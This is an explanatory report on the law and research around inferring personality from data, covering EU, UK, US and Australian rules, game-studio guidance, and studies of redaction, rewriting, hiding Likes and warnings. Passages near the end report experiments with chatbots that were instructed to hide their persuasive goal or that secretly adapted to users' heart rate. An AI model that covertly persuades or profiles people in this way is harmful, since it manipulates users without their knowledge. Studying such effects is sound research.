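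Under the GDPR, a company can rely on its contract with a user only for processing that is necessary to provide the service, and a puzzle game can run without measuring how agreeable its players are. Legitimate interests can cover security or bug fixing, but the company has to weigh them against the user's interests. That leaves consent for most commercial uses of a trait score. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice found that neither a contract nor the company's interest in advertising would normally justify personalised advertising without consent. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing its members' behaviour and targeting advertising at them without a valid legal basis.

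Consent must be informed and freely given. In Britain, a recovering gambling addict sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its profiling and marketing, and in January 2025 the High Court found that his gambling problem had undermined his consent. The Court of Appeal has since ruled that consent is assessed objectively, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026). An objective test depends on what the company asked and how the person answered, so it is presumably now harder for compulsive players to argue that they agreed only because they had lost control.

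People can also object to being profiled. If a company profiles them for direct marketing, they can object at any time and it must always stop. If it profiles them for another purpose on the basis of legitimate interests, it can continue after an objection only if it has compelling reasons.

They can also ask for a copy of their data, including inferred scores. The American academic David Carroll used this right against SCL, the group behind Cambridge Analytica, and received an incomplete answer. Britain's regulator ordered the company to give him the rest. The company did not comply, and a court fined it £15,000 in January 2019, but Carroll never got the full profile.

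The right to correct inaccurate data is less useful for personality traits, because a wrong score is hard to disprove. The best evidence would probably be the person's own score on a full questionnaire, but a company could dispute it on the grounds that people flatter themselves.

The strictest rule covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as rejecting a job application. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and in most cases the person can demand human review. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes such a decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. The same reasoning should apply to a vendor that sells employers a conscientiousness score, even if a recruiter formally makes the final choice.

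This protection is already weaker in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, provided people can contest them. Personality isn't one of the special categories of sensitive data, so the change covers most trait scores. The European Commission has also proposed amending the EU rule, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

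### What the Spanish and Belgian authorities ask of game studios

The games guidance, which appeared on 18 June 2026, is the first that European data protection authorities have written for the sector, according to the AEPD's *The Spanish and Belgian DPAs promote good data protection practices* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the guidance is not legally binding but expects companies to treat it as a benchmark.

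The authorities say a company can infer personality traits from play, such as aggressiveness, risk aversion, untrustworthiness and "overall psychological maturity". This goes further than the research supports, but the authorities also treat inaccuracy as a threat in itself. In their example, a company calculates a "financial risk factor" from someone's play and shares it with others, and the player is refused a loan or a job because the estimate is wrong.

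| Issue | What the authorities ask of studios |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Give a specific purpose for each inference, such as "balancing difficulty". "Improving the game" is too vague. |
| Consent | Get it for behavioural advertising, optional personalisation and profiling across platforms. Make refusing as easy as accepting. |
| Reuse | Don't turn data collected for fixing bugs into personalised offers without checking that the law allows it. |
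| Weaknesses | Don't infer or store signs of addiction or financial stress to increase engagement. |
| Offers | Don't use inferences to put pressure on players, for example with offers during a losing streak. |
| Loot boxes | Don't sell them to minors. For adults, make them optional and show the odds and the player's spending. |
| Children | Let only adult accounts switch on profiling meant to increase spending. |
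| Objections | Build the game so that it still works when a player turns profiling off. |
| Automated bans | Put an appeal button in the notice, with human review in a day or two. |

The ban on inferring weaknesses is the most important one for personality inference. The authorities reason that signs of addiction or financial stress "approximate" special category data. The ban avoids the question of whether an impulsiveness score is legally sensitive, and it targets the timed discount, the most troubling use of inference in games. Its wording is narrow enough to let a studio detect a player in difficulty and suggest a break, although the studio might need explicit consent if that counts as processing health data.

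The authorities also recommend that studios build profiles from a short period, such as the last three sessions, to avoid "lifetime dossiers". This could conflict with the duty to be accurate, because three sessions are enough to estimate a player's current skill but not a lasting trait. One bad week could make a calm person look aggressive. A studio that follows this advice should therefore not score personality from telemetry.

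Studios could most easily adopt the measures for telling players about this profiling. The authorities want studios to explain plainly what they infer about players in order to sell to them, such as how likely a player is to quit or spend heavily. They also suggest privacy labels in shops, similar to age ratings, and a record of each time the software puts a player in a behavioural segment.

### The EU's AI Act

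The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mentions personality directly. It bans some uses and sets conditions for others. The EU amended it in 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The table shows the dates after the amendment.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
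| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if it causes significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on social scoring from behaviour or personality characteristics | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on predicting crimes based solely on profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
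| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for hiring software | 2 December 2027 |

Companies that break a ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of the fines made public so far seems to concern personality inference, so how the bans apply to it has to be judged from the text of the law.

The ban on manipulation covers systems that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A face cream advertisement aimed at extraverts neither impairs that ability nor causes such harm. Under the Commission's guidelines on the bans, personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself. The ban is much more likely to cover a discount timed for a compulsive player, because losing the rent money is significant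 harm.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has a gap because it lists no personality traits. It protects children, but it protects impulsive adults only if their impulsiveness amounts to a disability, such as a gambling disorder, or if they are also in a vulnerable situation, such as poverty. Otherwise, a regulator would have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

The ban on social scoring fits inferred traits best. It applies when someone evaluates people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted" personality characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment. That treatment must be unjustified, disproportionate, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. Rejecting job applicants because of how they played a fantasy game at home seems to fall under this ban. Restricting chat for players with low inferred agreeableness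 is closer to the original setting, but it may well be disproportionate, because most of the restricted players would not be among the least agreeable.

The crime ban contains the word "solely", so police may still use a personality assessment to support a human judgement based on verifiable facts about a crime. It will be hard to check how much the assessment contributed to that judgement.

Vendors of video interviews have to consider the emotion ban, which the Commission interprets as covering recruitment. Software that uses a candidate's face or voice to report that they looked nervous would break the ban. Software that turns the same expressions into a neuroticism score nominally measures a trait rather than an emotion, and nobody has tested whether that takes it outside the ban.

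EU law allows hiring software but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping, data quality and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. It still exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that launches a personality game for recruiters in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged may therefore never have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The GDPR applies to all these systems in the meantime.

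The duty to tell users that a chatbot is an AI was not delayed, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. But it only requires disclosing that the user is talking to a machine. The chatbot that covertly assessed people in a 2024 experiment by Peters and colleagues would comply, since the participants knew they were talking to an AI. The duty to tell them about the assessment comes from the GDPR.

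### Advertising rules

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, restricts advertising on online platforms. Platforms must tell users the main reasons they are seeing an advertisement, and may not use special category data to profile people for targeted advertising. They also may not use profiling to target anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor. The rule on minors is stronger because it covers every trait. For example, a platform may show an adult advertisements chosen for an extraverted personality, but may not do the same for a user it is reasonably certain is 15.

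The act has already changed one kind of targeting by inference. LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the groups they had joined, and civil society organisations complained that this could reveal sensitive facts such as political opinions. After the Commission asked for information, LinkedIn switched the feature off in the EU in June 2024. Targeting people by their Facebook Likes could also reveal sensitive facts.

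These rules apply to services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks, and exempt the smallest companies. A single-player game or a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't clearly fall under them, though the GDPR still applies.

An EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Online campaigns may use personal data to target people only if they collected it from those people and got their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. The regulation also forbids profiling with special category data. SCL's method would fail the collection and consent requirements, because most people in its database had neither provided the data nor consented. A party could still legally ask its supporters to take a personality quiz and, with their consent, tailor its messages to the results. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements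 in the EU instead of applying the rules, so there has been little chance to see how the rules work on the largest platforms.

### The United States

The United States has long lacked a general federal privacy law. Of the state laws, California's deals most directly with inferred traits. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a company draws to create a profile of someone's "preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". This clearly covers a Big Five profile.

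California's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that people can ask to see the inferences a company has made about them, even if the company made them itself from public information. The company can refuse only if it shows that disclosure would reveal a trade secret, and it doesn't have to explain its algorithm. The right to delete is weaker because it covers only information collected from the person, which arguably excludes a score the company worked out. People can also stop companies from selling their data or sharing it for advertising across websites.

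From January 2027, California businesses that use software to replace human judgement in hiring and other significant decisions must tell people beforehand, explain the result on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. The regulator removed behavioural advertising from the final version of these rules. Colorado goes further on sensitive data by requiring consent for inferences that indicate, for example, a mental health condition.

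Employers also face an older limit in American disability law, which restricts medical examinations of applicants and staff. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that a company had broken this law by using a long personality test that psychologists also use to diagnose mental illness. Big Five questionnaires are not designed for diagnosis, so the ruling probably doesn't prohibit them, but it might prohibit a model that infers symptoms from applicants' speech.

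The main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its 2019 case over Cambridge Analytica was about deception, because Kogan's app had told users it would not collect their names or other identifying information but collected their Facebook IDs. Kogan and Alexander Nix settled and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. Facebook paid $5 billion in a separate settlement over its privacy practices. Neither case established that inferring voters' personalities was illegal, and the first might have been avoided if the app had told users the truth about what it collected.

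The FTC came closer to addressing inference in 2024, when it accused the location data company Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive characteristics, such as religious views and health decisions, that it had inferred from people's movements. That argument could extend to an inferred mental illness, but it is harder to apply to extraversion because the FTC has to show substantial injury to consumers.

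A separate law, COPPA, requires a parent's permission before a service collects personal information from children under 13. The FTC updated the rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. It considered adding inferred data to the definition of personal information but decided against it because the statute covers information collected from a child. A company with a parent's permission to collect telemetry therefore has no clear duty under COPPA to ask again before estimating the child's personality.

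The FTC's cases on games have been about data collection and spending. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $275 million over children's privacy and $245 million in refunds for designs that led players to make unwanted purchases. In January 2025 the maker of Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. California fined the mobile game company Jam City $1.4 million later that year, partly for sharing teenagers' data without permission. None of these cases involved a claim that a studio had inferred players' personalities, although the loot box order would protect some of the players whom such inferences could harm.

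### Inferences that nobody writes down

Regulators can enforce these rules only if they can find the inference. The British investigators who seized SCL's servers found a database containing personality scores. A chatbot may adapt to an anxious user without ever producing such a score, because it can infer the user's temperament again in each conversation from the chat or from stored memories about work and family. The GDPR still covers the processing while it happens, but someone who requested a copy of their data would receive the chats and memories without a personality score.

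Australia's Privacy Act defines personal information to include an opinion about an identifiable person, "whether the information or opinion is true or not" and whether or not it is recorded. On a plain reading, this covers a wrong guess about someone's personality, even one that exists only for the length of a chat. The act binds most companies with a turnover above 3 million Australian dollars, which includes most large game publishers, as Verma and colleagues note in *Personal Information Collection via Video Games* (2025).

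Australian practice is less clear than the definition. The information must be "about" the person, and in a case over telecommunications records, a tribunal decided that an internet address was about the service, not the customer. Telemetry might likewise not count as personal information until a company draws a conclusion from it. The privacy regulator took a broader view when it ruled that the convenience store chain 7-Eleven was handling personal information by turning customers' faces into encrypted codes from which it could infer age and gender. In 2023, the Australian government agreed in principle to state explicitly that personal information includes inferred information, but Verma and colleagues could not say whether or when this would happen. Australia's list of sensitive information includes health and biometric data but, like the European one, leaves out personality.

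## Can users or designers limit the inference?

The law can only restrict inferences that someone can find, so it also matters whether people can make them harder to draw. Personality is harder to hide than an address, which a person can delete, because the evidence for it is spread thinly over hundreds of posts, Likes or moves in a game. Most protections therefore make the estimate less accurate but don't prevent it, and some only tell people that an estimate exists.

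### Removing personal details from chat logs

Companies and researchers often strip names and other identifying details from chat logs before sharing them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how well this protects people, using complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used an open language model, Llama 3.3, to remove every message in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and then to infer each user's age bracket, gender and country from the rest.

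| Inference | F1, always naming the largest group | F1, conventional trained model | F1, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | .26 | .52 | .86 |
| Gender | .52 | .64 | .76 |
| Age bracket (four) | .23 | .48 | .51 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision, the share of people given a label who really belong to that group, with recall, the share of the group that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

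When the model labelled someone a woman, it was right 76% of the time, but it found only half of the women, which gives an F1 of 2 × .76 × .50 / 1.26 = .60. The F1 for men was .84, and the average weighted by group size was .76. The gain looks larger in F1 than in accuracy. The model classified roughly 76% of users correctly, compared with 66% if it had labelled everyone a man.

The model's errors followed stereotypes. In a sample of 600 of its explanations, Zaman and Garimella found that the model associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. In a sense these users kept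 their privacy, but the model gave them false profiles.

Among users whom the model ended up classifying correctly, the median amount of text it needed was the first 5% of their history for country and gender, the shortest stretch tested, and 70% for age. The 5% for gender partly reflects the model's default, since a model that labels everyone a man until there is evidence otherwise is right about men from the first message. For women, the median was 20%. The country result also needs some caution, because Portuguese identifies most Brazilians, and Zaman and Garimella describe inconsistently whether they removed place names or only counted them.

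The study covers demographics, not personality. Redaction would probably do even less against personality inference, which hardly relies on explicit statements. A filter could delete "I'm an introvert" but would leave the messages about quiet weekends. But there is also less to protect, since an ordinary chat history reveals a user's personality much less clearly than their country.

Cleaning one log also leaves the others available for inference. For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers had Google and YouTube histories as well. ChatGPT logs gave the best predictions of age, education and voting preference, while searches gave the best predictions of gender, religion and income.

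### Rewriting what you write

People could instead remove the clues themselves, if they knew what the clues were. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short invented comments. Each comment let a language model infer one of eight attributes, such as the writer's occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely it was that each attribute could be inferred. They recognised the right one 48% of the time, against 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%).

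Wang and colleagues then told the participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped the model from inferring the attribute, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's rewrites, which it made with the same information and a simple prompt. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in messages to chatbots, flagged 78% of the comments. Replacing the details with placeholders protected 24% of the flagged comments, and using vaguer words protected 12%.

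The most common mistake was rewording a comment without removing the clue. One comment revealed that its writer was a taxi driver by mentioning that people respected the writer more for "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the job. In another comment, which began "MBA felt right", replacing "MBA" with "getting my degree" was enough to hide the qualification.

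| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting the clue | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false information | 10% | 58% |

These rates come from 124 rewrites, which the researchers chose to include equal numbers of successes and failures where possible. The rates show which strategies work better, but overstate how often any of them would work in practice. The highest rate, for ambiguity, is based on about 14 rewrites.

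Real conversations are harder to protect because nobody tells users which attribute is at risk, and the same clue tends to come up again. If three messages each reveal someone's job and each rewrite has a 28% chance of working, all three rewrites will work only about 2% of the time.

Newer tools automate the process. *GRASP* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one language model guesses the writer's attributes from a text, another edits out the clues, and the two steps repeat. The editing model has to change as little as possible. The instructions in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) allow it to change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I", because that would invent information. By contrast, IncogniText, a tool mentioned in *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), adds false attributes to mislead whoever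 is guessing.

Rewriting tools mostly target facts like age, location and occupation, which a few words often reveal. Signs of extraversion are more spread out, and removing them all would mean cutting mentions of friends and parties too. If the tool runs on a company's servers, the company also receives the original text and can make the inference itself. A model small enough to run on a phone would avoid this. *AgentStealth* (2025) trains small models for the task, partly because cloud services are slow and expensive.

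Many people already have a chatbot polish their writing, which may hide some of their personality by accident. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that rewriting by language models reduced variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50%, and concluded that it interferes with drawing psychological insights from text. The meaning hardly changed, though, so clues in what people write about would survive. Rewriting also has the drawback of making people sound more alike.

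### Hiding Likes

A computer can work out which Likes a person would need to hide to avoid being targeted for a trait. In the simplest models, each Like adds a fixed amount to a person's score, and the company targets everyone whose score passes a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off for "extraverted" is 1.0 and someone's Likes add 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 1.3. Hiding the first Like lowers the score to 0.8, so the company no longer targets that person as extraverted.

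Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, applied this to myPersonality users, who had 218 Likes on average. They counted how many Likes people in the top 10% for a trait would have to hide, starting with the most revealing, to drop out of that group.

| Trait | Likes to hide, regression model | Likes to hide, naive Bayes model |
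|---|---|---|
| Openness | 7 | 37 |
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 24 |
| Extraversion | 4 | 58 |
| Agreeableness | 5 | 9 |
| Neuroticism | 9 | 125 |

The regression model is the one from the 2013 study of Likes. Naive Bayes treats each Like as separate evidence, so it counts Likes of five similar party pages as five signs that someone is a party-goer. Hiding one of those pages barely changes its prediction. Naive Bayes predicts slightly less well than the regression model, but a company that wanted to make hiding difficult could switch to it without telling anyone.

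Losing the label also makes only a modest difference, because a person who drops just below the top 10% still has a higher extraversion score than nearly nine in ten users. Only the company knows which Likes to hide, because only it has the model.

The protection from hiding Likes also fades as people add new ones. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, hid enough Likes to stop a model from labelling people as male, then imitated continued use by gradually adding Likes they had held back. Once the number of Likes had doubled, only 21.5% of the people were still protected. Hiding whole groups of related pages, including any that people liked later, kept 86.6% protected.

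In one example, a man with 88 Likes is no longer labelled "Republican" once he hides his Likes for "Conservative" and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A. By the time he has 175 Likes, he is labelled Republican again. Hiding every Like in the two groups those belong to, roughly right-wing politics and Christianity, prevents this but leaves 149 Likes instead of 173 for recommendations he might want.

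Goethals and colleagues also checked how well the remaining Likes predicted the Big Five. Hiding gender, politics or sexual orientation mostly reduced accuracy only a little. They say even these small losses could be a disadvantage for users who like personalisation, but they can't judge how much value is lost. The small losses also mean that hiding one sensitive fact does little to hide a user's personality. Goethals and colleagues did not test hiding the personality traits themselves over time.

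### Warnings and self-knowledge

Warnings are meant to weaken messages based on an inference, not to prevent the inference itself. Simchon and colleagues proposed a browser extension that would learn a user's personality and flag political advertisements that match it suspiciously well. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested the idea with simulated pop-ups in three studies of people in Britain with especially high or low openness. Each person rated the persuasiveness of five advertisements that did not match their openness, five that did, and five that matched and appeared with a pop-up warning. In the later studies, the warning began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

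| Study | People | Not matched | Matched | Matched, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The warning had a statistically significant effect only in Study 2b (p = .046), and the researchers judged the effect to be practically zero in all three studies, which seems a little too strong. They counted any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but the whole advantage of matching was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a warning that removed half of it could have been classed as having no effect. On average, the pop-up warnings removed about 0.04 points, or roughly a quarter of the advantage, which supports the title's claim that they did not eliminate it.

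The participants may have had little reason to object to the matching, because they knew it used their answers to earlier surveys, not traits inferred without their knowledge. Some may have read the warning as a recommendation. The studies measured ratings, not clicks, so a warning might still reduce clicks.

A real extension would raise many false alarms. Suppose 2% of the advertisements someone sees are deliberately matched, and the extension flags all of those plus the best-matching tenth of the rest. It would flag about 12 in every 100, and only one in six warnings would be correct. The extension would also need a personality profile of its user, which the user wants nobody to have.

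Teaching users about their own personality looks more promising at first. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) showed 284 British women ten beauty advertisements from the 2017 Facebook campaign, half written for extraverts and half for introverts, and asked which were aimed at people like them. Women who had just filled in a short extraversion questionnaire and seen their score were right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for those who had received feedback on an unrelated trait. In a second experiment, the questionnaire helped even without feedback, but reading a description of extraversion did not.

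People who spot a matched advertisement may still be persuaded by it, however. In the pop-up studies, warnings identified the matched advertisements, yet most of the advantage of matching remained. The detection task was also easier than spotting such advertisements in real life, because participants knew that the advertisements targeted personality types and the questionnaire directed them to the right trait. Someone scrolling through a feed would have to suspect this without being told.

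Telling people what a message is trying to achieve may work better than telling them that it is tailored to them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its goal. It moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no difference (13.1 points), unsurprisingly, since nearly everyone already knew. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found the same for written messages. But when people in the chatbot study saw its instructions as well as the label, including the order to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

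This evidence is indirect, because the chatbot did not match its arguments to anyone's personality, but it suggests why the pop-ups achieved so little. People already know that a political advertisement is trying to persuade them, so learning that its style suits them gives them no new reason to doubt it. A chatbot that seems merely informative can lose more influence when people learn that it is trying to persuade them. Such a disclosure also depends on the sender's honesty, and its effect may fade as people get used to it.

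*Sensed but Not Told* tested disclosure with a chatbot that did adapt to the person. Twenty-four people in virtual reality headsets debated a chatbot that secretly received their heart rate and pupil size in some conversations. Before the researchers told them about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had these signals. Afterwards, the gap was 0.33 points. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could explain the drop. There was also no clear evidence that the signals had less effect on people's opinions after disclosure. Even when people knew about the sensing, they couldn't tell which replies it had shaped.

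### What designers can do

Designers can limit inference more reliably than users because they decide what data to record. Each of the main options has a drawback and still allows some inference.

| Design | What it costs | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less telemetry | Bugs and cheating are harder to trace | Inference from data the game still needs |
| Process data on the device | Battery life, and smaller models | Sending the finished score to the company |
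| Delete data quickly | Long-term trends disappear | Use of scores calculated before deletion |
| Show users their profile | Some people will dislike what they see | Use of the profile for advertising |
| Keep game balancing apart from sales | Lost revenue | Predictions from purchase records |

The simplest way to limit inference is to collect less data, and under European law companies are already supposed to collect no more than they need. A studio that knows 60% of players fail level 7 can tell that the level is too hard without knowing which players failed. The game could send totals and leave the individual logs on the player's machine. Similarly, headsets need to track movement but don't need to upload it. Researchers inferred Beat Saber players' income from movement recordings they downloaded from a public leaderboard.

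Processing data on the user's device goes further. *VirtualIdentity* (2018) describes a system that computes the features for Big Five detection there, so that neither the text nor the features reach the server. The company can still learn the sensitive result, for example if a phone infers that its owner is anxious and then requests advertisements for anxious people.

Keeping behavioural records for only a short time protects users less than one might expect. By the earlier formula for adding up acts, the total of a hundred acts that share causes besides the trait correlates .52 with the trait, and the total of ten correlates .42. Deleting 90% of the record therefore lowers the correlation by only about a fifth. Similarly, a twentieth of a user's ChatGPT history was often enough to reveal their country. Deletion is more effective against inferences that improve slowly as data accumulates,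 such as age in the ChatGPT study.

Showing people their profile at least tells them that one exists. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel that displays its current guesses about the user, such as their gender, and its confidence in each. Users can override a guess, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer to fit. The panel covers demographics, which people know about themselves. They are less reliable judges of their personality, since participants in the Tartu experiment were about equally happy with two profiles that agreed only moderately. Correcting a profile also gives the company the person's own account of themselves, which is better than its guess. A button that turns the profiling off would avoid that, and *Sensed but Not Told* recommends such a mode for chatbots that read body signals.

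Separating balancing from sales means that the software that sets the difficulty can use data on how someone plays, but the shop's software can't. A losing streak could then lead to an easier level but not to a timed discount. This appears to be an untested proposal, and restricting the data would not be enough, because a studio could still make a level harder so that players buy extra lives, even if the shop had no play data. The studio would also have to keep spending out of the measures it uses to tune difficulty. Compulsive buyers would still be visible in the shop's own records, and a studio that wanted to suggest a break to them would need an exception that lets it use those records for protection only.
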